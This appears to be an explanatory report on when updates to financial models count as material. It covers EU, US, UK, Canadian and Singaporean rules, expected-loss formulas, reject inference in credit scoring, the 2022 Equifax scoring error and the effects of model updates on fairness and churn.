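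These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline, and postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template in their plans for monitoring systems after release.

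The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also describes an exemption for systems already on the market. A high-risk system released before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppose a lender starts using a supplier's credit model in 2027, and the supplier retrains it every quarter on new loans. If this retraining counts as a significant design change, the model comes under the Act with its first update after 2 December 2027. If only a new architecture or a new purpose counts, the supplier could keep replacing the model's parameters for years without a conformity assessment.

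## When a model error or a model change is material

American and European rules on updates depend on words such as "significant" and "substantial". A lender whose supplier retrains its credit model every quarter has to decide whether each new version is a big enough change to report, test again or hold back. Banks and auditors have dealt with this question, which they call materiality, for decades, and some regulators have set numerical thresholds for it.

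### Putting a price on an error

A firm can measure the importance of an error by the money it expects to lose before it notices and corrects the error:

M = X × T × Σ<sub>j</sub> (Δe<sub>j</sub> × c<sub>j</sub>)

Here *X* is the exposure, the number of decisions the model makes each month, and *T* is the number of months until the firm corrects the error. For each kind of error *j*, Δe<sub>j</sub> is the change in its rate, as a share of all decisions, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is the average cost of one such error.

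Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank retrains the model that blocks suspicious card payments. Out of 10 million payments a month, the new version misses 200 more frauds, which cost the bank €120 each, and blocks 2,000 fewer honest payments, which cost it €3 each in phone calls and lost fees. The overall error rate falls, so the update would pass a non-inferiority test on that rate if the test set were large enough. But the bank loses €24,000 more a month to fraud and saves only €6,000 on wrongly blocked payments. If it takes three months to notice and fix the problem, *M* is €54,000.

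On the day of release, before any outcomes arrive, the bank can calculate the maximum loss from the update. If the two versions disagree on 0.05 percent of payments, at most 5,000 payments a month can turn out worse. Even if all of them were missed frauds, the update would cost at most €600,000 a month, which is far above the real loss.

*T* depends on the size of the error, because small changes take longer to detect. The betting monitor in the last section needed about 270 cases to detect a five-point rise in the error rate and about 1,450 to detect a two-point rise. Before detection, the larger rise caused about 14 extra errors and the smaller one about 29. Halving the rise roughly quadruples the detection time, which doubles the total damage. A firm that ignores small changes in the error rate can therefore lose more from them than from the large ones it catches quickly.

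*M* is an average, so it hides rare large losses. One version of a model might cost a bank €500,000 every month, while another costs nothing in 999 months out of 1,000 and €500 million in the remaining one. Both have the same expected monthly loss, but only the second could bankrupt a bank with €300 million of capital.

A separate calculation for each model also misses errors that several models share. Suppose five models each have monthly losses that typically vary by €1 million around their average. If the variations are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined loss varies by about €2.2 million. If all five models rely on the same faulty income data, the combined loss varies by €5 million.

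The formula includes only the firm's own costs, not harm to other people. Suppose each wrongly blocked payment also costs the customer €20 in wasted time. The 2,000 fewer blocks are then worth €46,000 a month, which is more than the cost of the extra fraud, so the update becomes an improvement. A firm can include such costs, but only if someone decides to put a price on them.

The word "material" comes from accounting and securities law, where a misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. As a rule of thumb, many companies and auditors treated errors of less than 5 percent, for instance of profit, as immaterial. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors small enough to stay under such a ceiling. The next year, in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99,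 the commission's staff accepted 5 percent as a first step but warned against relying on it alone. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or increases managers' pay.

### The American guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2.

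The agencies' concepts roughly match the terms of the formula. *Model exposure* is how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. *Model purpose* is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. The agencies separately consider *inherent risk*, which takes the place of the error rate and rises with a model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A simple model that prices half of a bank's loans can therefore have low inherent risk and still be highly material.

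More material models need more testing, validation and monitoring. For a model that a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Models with large exposure or an important purpose need more rigorous oversight. The agencies also advise banks to assess risk across all their models, including models that depend on one another or share data, which partly addresses the problem of shared errors.

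SR 26-2 grades models, but it has no test for grading a change to a model. The agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, and that its timing and frequency vary with how often and how much the model changes. A bank that retrains a fraud model every month has to decide for itself whether each version needs a new validation. The 2011 guidance was firmer on this point, since it said that banks should validate material changes, although it did not define them either. Other differences are:

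| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods of this kind; simple arithmetic and rule-based software don't count |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its materiality |
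| Banks it is aimed at | Banks of all sizes, though the FDIC mostly exempted those below $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The exclusion covers systems that generate text or images and systems that act on their own. The guidance still covers other machine learning models, such as credit scores and fraud detectors. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including the excluded systems.

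The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the same reservation by adding the word "alone" to its statement that non-compliance will not lead to criticism.

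Supporters of the new guidance think the old guidance made banks too cautious. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says the 2011 text was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new one also accounts for the risk of not using models. For example, if validating a better fraud detector takes six months, the old version lets through fraud in the meantime that the new one would have stopped.

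American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion piece, reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. Its author accepts that the 2011 rules suited conventional statistical models and fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. The guidance does not settle who is responsible when an error spreads through a chain of AI agents, where each agent's output feeds the next. The author also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. Banks may therefore be wrong to assume that examiners will treat the new guidance as optional.

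On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners that fills part of the gap. The framework uses "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) sets the strictness of controls by what could happen if a system fails or somebody misuses it, not by how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that drafts internal documents.

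The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists the seven factors used to assign the tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting, where a person still takes part, in the second.

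Reversibility and autonomy help to show when a change is material even though the model stays the same. Suppose a bank's assistant used to suggest refunds and now issues them directly. Its error rate is the same, but nobody catches a wrong refund before the money leaves. Steptoe makes the same point about an agent's permissions and its access to customer data. The framework also encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes to their models, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. None of this is binding on banks.

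### The European thresholds

European banks can get permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against loans. Each loan counts towards the bank's *risk-weighted assets* in proportion to its risk, and the bank must hold capital worth at least a set percentage of the total. A model that rates borrowers as safer therefore lets the bank hold less capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets numbers for changes to these models:

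| Effect of the change on risk-weighted assets | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole group's total for credit risk by 1.5% or more | Get permission first |
| Cuts the total for the loans the model covers by 15% or more | Get permission first |
| Cuts the total for those loans by 5% to 15% | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Any smaller cut, or any increase | Report it afterwards, at least once a year |

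An annex lists kinds of change that need permission or advance notice whatever their numerical effect. A bank that is unsure which category applies must choose the stricter one, and it must not split a material change into smaller ones. Without the rule against splitting, a bank could make four successive cuts of 4.9 percent, each too small to need advance notice, and reduce the total by 18 percent.

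The size of the model's portfolio determines which of the two permission thresholds a change reaches first. If the portfolio makes up less than a tenth of the group's risk-weighted assets, a change reaches the 15 percent threshold first. If it makes up half, a 3 percent cut in the portfolio's risk-weighted assets lowers the group's total by 1.5 percent, which reaches the other threshold.

The thresholds allow fairly large changes in a small model's predictions without permission. Suppose a model covers a uniform pool of home loans, less than a tenth of the group's total, and estimates that 2 percent of borrowers will default each year. Under the EU's capital formula for home loans, lowering the estimate to 1.6 percent would cut the pool's risk-weighted assets by about 13 percent. Under the quantitative thresholds alone, that change requires only advance notice, which gives the supervisor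 two months to object. Lowering the estimate to 1.5 percent would cut risk-weighted assets by 16.5 percent and require permission. If the true default rate were still 2 percent, a bank could therefore underestimate defaults by a fifth without reaching the permission threshold.

The numerical thresholds measure changes in required capital, not accuracy. A new version that confuses safe borrowers with risky ones can misjudge thousands of people and still pass every threshold if total required capital stays the same. Increases don't count, so a model that wrongly raises its risk estimates triggers no numerical limit. This makes sense for a regulator worried about banks holding too little capital, but it does not protect a borrower whom the model wrongly rates as risky.

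In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for the EU's banking supervisors, proposed a revision of the 2014 regulation. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) keeps the percentages for changes to a model but shortens the list of changes that always need permission. Supervisors had received so many applications that banks waited too long to introduce improvements and repair known faults. The EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on the conditions for assessing the materiality of extensions* describes the draft as submitted to the European Commission and not yet applicable, so the 2014 regulation still applies.

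The shorter list covers changes to a model's basic design, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network or basing the model on another company's ratings instead of the bank's own default records. It also includes any change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or spreads them across risk grades, but each bank would define "fundamentally" for itself.

The EBA considered dropping the list for some types of change and relying on quantitative thresholds. It estimated that if it relied on thresholds fully, about 70 percent of the material changes of the previous three years would no longer have counted as material, and it considered that reduction unwarranted. It kept design changes on the list because a redesigned model may look harmless when the bank introduces it but produce very different results in a recession.

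In the draft, the EBA also makes clear that recalibrating or re-estimating a model counts as a change even if only the data are new. Some people could read a passage in the 2014 regulation as exempting such updates. A bank that adds the latest year of data annually and keeps the approved method can usually report the change afterwards. Re-estimating with other new data requires two months' notice. The numerical thresholds and the ranking test apply in both cases.

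A bank would have to treat modifications of the same nature, or different modifications made at the same time, as one change. It could split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it gave the supervisor a plan. The EBA does not say whether yearly recalibrations count as modifications of the same nature. If they do not, small cuts could add up, because the calculation compares each version with the one just before it.

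When one change affects several models, the draft requires the bank to check the 1.5 percent limit for each model separately. Suppose a new definition of default affects five models, each covering 8 percent of the group's risk-weighted assets, and cuts each model's risk-weighted assets by 12 percent. Each cut lowers the group's total by just under 1 percent, so none of the five needs permission under the limit, although together they lower the total by 4.8 percent. The EBA chose this approach partly to reduce the burden on banks. All five changes would still need advance notice, and a large enough shift in which loans count as defaults would need permission under the list.

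The draft has a separate limit for using an existing model on new kinds of loan. A bank would need permission if the new loans' risk-weighted assets were at least 15 percent of those the model already covers. Below that, it would still need permission unless it could show that the model's data represented the new loans. Unlike the others, this limit applies to a change in the operational profile, and it is based on growth in the risk-weighted assets the model covers instead of savings in capital.

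A separate EU regulation covers models that measure trading risk. It also requires permission for material changes and four weeks' notice of all other changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other regulators give criteria without percentages. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The authority expects these banks to sort all their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Materiality includes measures of size, such as the amount of money or number of customers that depend on a model, as well as the model's purpose and its importance to the bank's decisions. The American approach is similar,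 but the British authority expects the banks it covers to comply.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks and includes AI models. Institutions have to give each model a risk rating and match their controls to it. The guideline also covers models that adjust their own parameters, which have no release date on which somebody could ask whether the change is material. One solution is to compare such a model's current behaviour at regular intervals with that of the last fully checked version, and to treat any difference beyond a set limit as a material change.

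The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers generative AI and AI agents, which the American guidance excludes. Financial institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would have a year to comply once the guidelines were final.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

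A fixed percentage is easy to check, and a bank can work out in advance whether a change exceeds it. It also gives people a reason to stay just below it, as Levitt's complaint about company accounts shows. The ban on splitting changes prevents one way of doing this, but the EBA's rule on simultaneous changes allows another. Suppose a bank wants to make a change that cuts a model's risk-weighted assets by 20 percent. If it adds an unrelated change that raises them by 7 percentage points, the combined cut is 13 percent, which is below the permission threshold. The bank would have to report the effect of each change, so an attentive supervisor could notice the offset and object. The American nuclear regulator's rules for bundled changes are stricter about such offsets.

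Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. The EBA considered doing so and concluded that a lower threshold would mostly catch changes that nobody had classed as material, so supervisors would spend their time on false alarms.

Judgement can account for things that percentages don't measure, such as a redesign whose effects will appear only in a recession. But the people judging often have a stake in the answer, because a bank has to wait for permission only if it classifies its change as material. Under the EBA's draft, a bank could set its limit on ranking changes just above the level its planned updates will reach. As safeguards, independent reviewers inside the bank must check the classification, and the supervisor receives the reasoning. The American guidance also recommends independent challenge, but a bank does not face criticism solely for ignoring this advice.

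The European rules reduce both problems by treating a change as material if it either crosses a numerical threshold or has a listed feature. A fundamental redesign needs permission even if it has little effect on capital, and so does a routine-looking recalibration that frees enough capital. But this leads to more applications, and European supervisors were slow in the first place because they had so many.

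For a frequently retrained model, the two methods suit different decisions. People can judge the design of the training pipeline once and review it when the design changes. A program can then check each new version against fixed limits on the share of decisions that change, the rate of each kind of error and the expected loss *M*. Somebody other than the model's developers should set these limits relative to the last version that people reviewed in full, before seeing the new version's results.

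## Credit decisions

A lender can limit the expected loss from a new version only if it can count the version's errors. In credit scoring, that count is late because a borrower may take a year or more to default, and incomplete because the lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Waiting for defaults

Lenders usually call a loan bad once the borrower has been behind on payments for a set time. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses three consecutive months. Many defaults come much later than that, so a lender might judge its loans after 12 months. If it retrains its model every quarter, it will introduce version 12 when the first loans granted using version 8 are a year old.

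Measuring the default rate before the loans' terms end gives misleading results. Suppose a lender grants 1,000 three-year loans, and 100 of the borrowers (10 percent) will eventually default. After a year, 40 have defaulted, 160 have repaid early and 800 are still paying. The lender would calculate a default rate of 4 percent if it counted the open loans as good, and 20 percent if it counted only finished loans.

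In the meantime, lenders periodically test whether applicants' characteristics have the same distribution as when they fitted the model, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). They can run this test before they know who defaults, but it can't show that people with the same characteristics have started to default more often.

### Applicants who never got a loan

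Missing outcomes can far outnumber known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub refused 337,277 of the 390,644 applications in the paper's 2012 sample, so even years later the records show repayment outcomes for fewer than one applicant in seven.

Refused applicants also tend to be riskier, so a lender can't assume they would have behaved like accepted ones. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. In the random group, 66 percent of borrowers turned out bad, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the rate was 30 percent, these figures imply that about 78 percent of the people it refused would have turned out bad and the other 22 percent would have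 repaid.

Retraining can make gaps in a lender's data permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formally describes a cycle in which the lender publishes a model, sees outcomes only for the applicants the model accepts, and trains the next version on those outcomes. If version 7 wrongly refuses nearly all taxi drivers, version 8 will have almost no data on taxi drivers with which to correct the mistake.

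Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of this cycle. A test of the resulting model on accepted applicants suggested that only 1.4 percent of the loans it chose would go bad. On a fresh sample of all applicants, the figure was 21 percent. The first test was too easy because earlier versions of the model had already rejected most of the risky applicants.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using those estimates in training. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on Monedo's data with several such methods and tested them on the random group. The table gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent:

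| Method | What it does about refused applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Trains on accepted applicants only | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assumes none would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Bureau score | Labels them by their score from a credit bureau | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them good or bad by the current model's score | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Groups them by score and labels an assumed share of each group bad | 24.0% |
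| Heckman model | Models the approval decision together with repayment | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only those about whom a simple model is confident | 22.1% |

Most of the methods did little or made things worse. Self-learning, Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, did best, but the gain is small in absolute terms. A model that accepts 30 percent of the random group accepts about 590 people, so self-learning leads to about ten fewer bad loans than ignoring refusals.

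The hard cutoff and reweighting assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if staff refuse people for reasons the data don't record. For example, a loan officer may turn down someone with a good score because of a court judgment over an unpaid debt. Parcelling can allow for these reasons if the lender correctly guesses how much riskier they make the refused applicants. The Heckman model is meant to estimate their effect from the data. In the simulations, it beat self-learning only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scoring model's decisions, and it did badly when overrides were rare.

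Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why it is difficult to correct for hidden reasons behind approval decisions. One standard approach needs a *shadow variable*, which predicts default but has no influence on the approval decision once the applicant's other characteristics and eventual outcome are taken into account. Lenders try to use every characteristic that predicts default, so none is left to serve as a shadow variable. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

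The records of refused applicants may also differ from those of borrowers. In LendingClub's data, the credit department may have reduced the loan amount recorded for a borrower, while the amount recorded for a refused applicant is the full sum requested. A model trained on both groups could wrongly treat this difference as a difference in behaviour.

Correcting the test may help more than correcting the training. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a *Bayesian evaluation*, in which the lender tests a new model on accepted and refused applicants together. The lender uses its current model to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default, draws an outcome at random with that probability, and calculates the new model's score. It repeats this many times and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this method's estimates of the bad-loan rate were typically off by 1.3 points, compared with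 3.6 points for a test on accepted applicants alone.

For an average loan of $375 with half of it lost on default, the researchers estimate a gain of $2.97 per loan from self-learning and $29.27 from using better estimates to choose the acceptance rate. The second figure looks too high, because they also report a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. Even $21 would be about seven times the gain from self-learning.

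Bayesian evaluation relies on the current model's predictions for the applicants it refused. In the simulations, it still outperformed a test on accepted applicants when the researchers severely corrupted those predictions. But if version 7 is wrong about taxi drivers, the evaluation will use wrong outcomes for them, and a version 8 that has learned to assess them fairly will appear to make more errors.

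### Random approvals and credit-bureau data

If a lender approves some applicants at random, it can see whether they repay instead of guessing. But on the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume for their profit estimates, it would lose about $80 on each randomly approved loan, or about $158,000 on 1,967 of them. Many of these borrowers would also be unable to repay and would then have a default on their record.

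A lender can cut the cost by approving only a few of the people it would otherwise refuse, but then it learns less. Suppose it would refuse 1,000 people a month but approves a random 2 percent of them, which gives 240 loans a year. If 40 percent of those loans default, the 95 percent interval for the default rate among the refused runs from about 34 to 46 percent. An interval that wide can show that a cutoff is badly wrong, but it is too coarse for comparing two similar versions.

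Credit bureaus are another source of data on refused applicants, because people refused by one lender often have debts with others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of both approved and refused mortgage applicants and estimates their risk from defaults on their other loans. More than 90 percent of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan on their report, a similar share had a credit card, and about half had a car loan.

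Other loans are an imperfect substitute. Someone who keeps up with a $50 card payment might not manage a $1,500 mortgage payment. People without other loans provide no such evidence, and their risk may also be the hardest to judge in other ways. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) adds that buying bureau data on refused applicants can be unrealistic for some lenders. In the Monedo test, labelling refused applicants by bureau score did worse than ignoring them, but records of actual payments should be more informative than a score, which is only a prediction.

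### Pricing the 10,000 loans

Even with complete outcomes, an error rate does not show what a version costs. The lender in the earlier example compared two versions on the same 10,000 past loans and found that the new one corrected 150 errors and made 120 new ones. Suppose that a default costs the lender $6,000 and a lost good customer $600, and that the errors divide as follows:

| | New errors | Corrections | Change in cost |
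|---|---|---|---|
| People who default | 40 approved | 30 caught | +$60,000 |
| People who repay | 80 refused | 120 admitted | −$24,000 |

The new version makes 30 fewer errors but costs the lender $36,000 more. That is $3.60 per applicant, or $720,000 for a lender with 200,000 applicants a year, if they resemble the people in the test.

The test is too small to establish this. Write *x* for the change in cost on each loan, which is $6,000, −$6,000, $600, −$600 or, for the 9,730 loans on which the versions agree, zero. The standard error of the average is

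SE = √(Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / n = $5.09,

so the 95 percent interval runs from about −$6.40 to +$13.60 per applicant. For a year's applicants, that is anything from a saving of $1.3 million to a loss of $2.7 million. The same 10,000 loans were enough to show that the error rate had not risen by 0.1 points. If the lender had set a margin in money as well, even a generous $5 per applicant, the new version would have failed.

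The interval is so wide because the 70 defaulters whom the two versions treat differently account for 97 percent of Σx². The lender would need about 157,000 loans to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $3.60.

The result also depends on the relative cost of the two errors. The new version is cheaper whenever a default costs less than four times as much as losing a good customer. Kozodoi and colleagues assume small loans on which a default costs about $155 and a good customer brings in $65, a ratio of 2.4. At those figures, the update would save about $1,050.

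At these prices, both versions also approve too many people. A default costs the lender $6,000 and a repaid loan earns it $600, so the lender breaks even when the probability of default is 9.1 percent. Of the 160 people whom only the new version approves, 25 percent default, and of the 110 whom only the old version approves, 27 percent do, so the lender loses money on both groups. If it approved only the people both versions approve, it would save $132,000 compared with the old version. Choosing the right cutoff therefore matters more here than choosing between the versions. But the stricter rule would also turn away 80 more people who would have repaid.

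### When the default probability is wrong

Lenders also use predicted probabilities to set interest rates and set aside money for losses. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the share of the loan lost on default times the amount owed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* notes that the probability of default is often considered the most influential of the three, because it varies most between customers.

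Suppose a new version of the model understates the probability of default by 0.5 percentage points on a $1 billion portfolio, and the lender loses 60 percent of each defaulted loan. The lender would then underestimate defaults by $5 million and expected losses by $3 million. If it normally earns 1 percent a year on its loans, $3 million is 30 percent of its annual profit.

A test of how well the model ranks borrowers would miss this, because the ranking stays the same. Only a comparison of predicted and actual defaults can show it, and that takes time and many loans. If the model predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default in a year, a lender with 10,000 loans of $100,000 expects 200 defaults and gets about 250. Chance alone would usually move the count by about 14 either way, so the error is obvious after a year. A lender with 400 loans of $2.5 million expects eight defaults and gets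 about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors that cancel out on average can still cost a lender money. Suppose the model understates the risk of half the applicants by 0.5 points and overstates the risk of the other half by the same amount. The lender offers the first half loans that are too cheap and the second half loans that are too expensive. The first half are more likely to accept, so the loans the lender makes are riskier on average than the model predicted.

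### The Equifax error of 2022

In spring 2022, Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sent lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March and put test code into live use. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. For example, if a model considered how long ago a borrower last paid late and the fixed date were a year in the past, a late payment from three years ago would look only two years old.

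This was a coding fault, not a retraining. The scoring models were unchanged but received wrong inputs, so earlier tests of the models were not evidence that the scores lenders got were accurate. Retraining can cause the same kind of harm, a sudden shift in many people's scores that no individual lender or applicant can easily see.

Equifax (2022) said the problem ended on 6 April, while the CFPB said it ended on 8 April. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* explains that Equifax partly fixed the problem on 6 April and completely fixed it on 8 April.

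Counts of the people affected also differ. In August 2022, Equifax announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB found that scores had fallen by at least 25 points for 139,000 people and by at least 10 points for more than 600,000. Equifax's figure probably includes scores that rose. A letter published by Senator Warren's office cites a report that 18 percent of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, which were off by an average of eight points.

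If that share was typical, scoring just 25 recent applications with both the old code and the new would have had a 99 percent chance of turning up at least one difference and so catching the fault. Equifax made such a comparison, on a much larger scale, only after the error.

Years later, in January 2025, Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* gives the penalty as $15 million. That sum also covers Equifax's failures in handling customers' disputes, so the share due to the scoring error is unknown. Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) reports a $725,000 settlement with New York, where the error allegedly lowered the scores of 76,000 people. Newsday reports that this amount included penalties and restitution. Pennsylvania, where about 51,000 people were affected, received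 a $470,000 penalty and $15,000 in costs.

The largest sum is a $100 million settlement with the people affected. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) counts about four million of them, including everyone whose reported score or underlying data differed at all. Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), the payment is not a penalty, and Equifax denies breaking the law. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) reports that the court will consider final approval on 22 January 2027. It also reports that the plaintiffs expect each valid claim to pay between $95 and $280.

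In June 2022, Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, told investors that the impact of the error would be "quite small, not something that is meaningful to Equifax". The company later explained that he was referring to its own finances. An error with little effect on a firm's finances can still matter a great deal to people who paid more for a car loan because of it. Equifax also maintained that only a small number of people with changed scores may have received a different credit decision, while the CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both could be true, since a few thousand is a small share of four million.

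### Who gets refused

A lender's loss figure also doesn't show which applicants the lender refuses. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies updates by looking at the set of models that perform almost equally well, any of which the developer might choose as the replacement. If those models disagree about an applicant, the decision depends on which one the developer happens to pick.

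There are few published figures on how often retraining reverses real credit decisions, but even a modest rate can affect many people. In the loan example, the versions disagree on 2.7 percent of loans. With 200,000 similar applicants a year, 5,400 would get a different answer depending on the version, and 4,000 of those would have repaid.

Equally good models do not always disagree much, as Singh and Castillo found for predictions of reoffending. Credit scorers limit disagreement by avoiding modelling choices where a small change would produce a very different model, according to *Comment*, a contribution to a debate about credit scoring.

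*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers report how much equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, and use this to find the people affected. A lender could train ten such models and send an application to a loan officer if three of the ten would refuse it. The officer could then ask for more information, since the disagreement would not show whether the applicant would repay.

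Models that make the same decisions can base them on different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a study of two credit models with identical predictions on every case, one of which was influenced by gender while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Their error rates on those cases were therefore the same, but their decisions might diverge once the applicants changed.

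The explanation a refused applicant receives can be just as unstable. To find the main reason for a low score, a lender can compare the applicant with a group of reference borrowers. In simulated data, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) changed only how the reference borrowers were chosen, and the main reason changed for 32 percent of applicants. The most common switch was from late payments to credit-card borrowing, so an applicant may be told to pay down a card when late payments are the bigger problem.

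Refused applicants may also be close to approval. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a mortgage applicant with a score of 662 and lists alternative plans for getting approved, including raising the score by 6 to 15 points. The Equifax error lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points. Retraining can also change what an applicant needs for approval, so a plan may no longer work after the applicant has spent a year following it.

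Losses can also fall unevenly between groups. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) sorted American mortgage applicants into clusters with similar finances. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8 percent of Black applicants and 20.3 percent of White applicants. These figures measure refusals, not errors, and factors outside the clustering, such as credit history, may explain part of the gap. But a lender that tracks only its total loss would not notice if an update widened such a gap.

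Counting other people's losses can change whether an update does more good than harm, as with the fraud detector in the last section. In the loan example, the new version refuses 40 fewer good payers than the old one. If a refusal costs a good payer $1,000 in higher interest elsewhere, applicants gain $40,000, which outweighs the lender's extra $36,000 in losses. But the new version also approves ten more people who default. If each of them loses $3,000 through collection fees and a damaged credit record, the update again does more harm than good, by $26,000 in total.

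The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what other lenders do. The new version refuses 360 of the 9,000 good payers in the test, or 4 percent. If five lenders used unrelated models with that error rate, the chance that all five would refuse the same good payer would be about one in ten million. If all five bought the same model from one supplier, that chance would be 4 percent, and an update to the model would change all five answers on the same day.

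## Trading

A firm that trades shares by computer usually knows within seconds or days whether a trade lost money, while a lender may wait a year or more to learn that a loan was a mistake. Market prices are also public, so the firm can estimate what would have happened on trades it did not make. But a faulty trading program can repeat one mistake a thousand times a second. The loss depends on how large a position the program builds and how long it runs before somebody stops it.

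### How much a fault can cost

A firm can calculate an upper limit on the loss before it knows anything about a new version's error rate:

L ≤ R × Q × D × T

Here *R* is the largest number of orders the program can send per second, *Q* is the largest order in dollars, *D* is the largest adverse price move as a share of the price, and *T* is the number of seconds until shutdown. Suppose a program can send 100 orders a second of up to $5,000 each, prices move against it by at most 1 percent, and staff need a minute to stop it. It can trade up to $30 million in that minute and lose at most $300,000. If staff need 45 minutes, it can lose at most $13.5 million.

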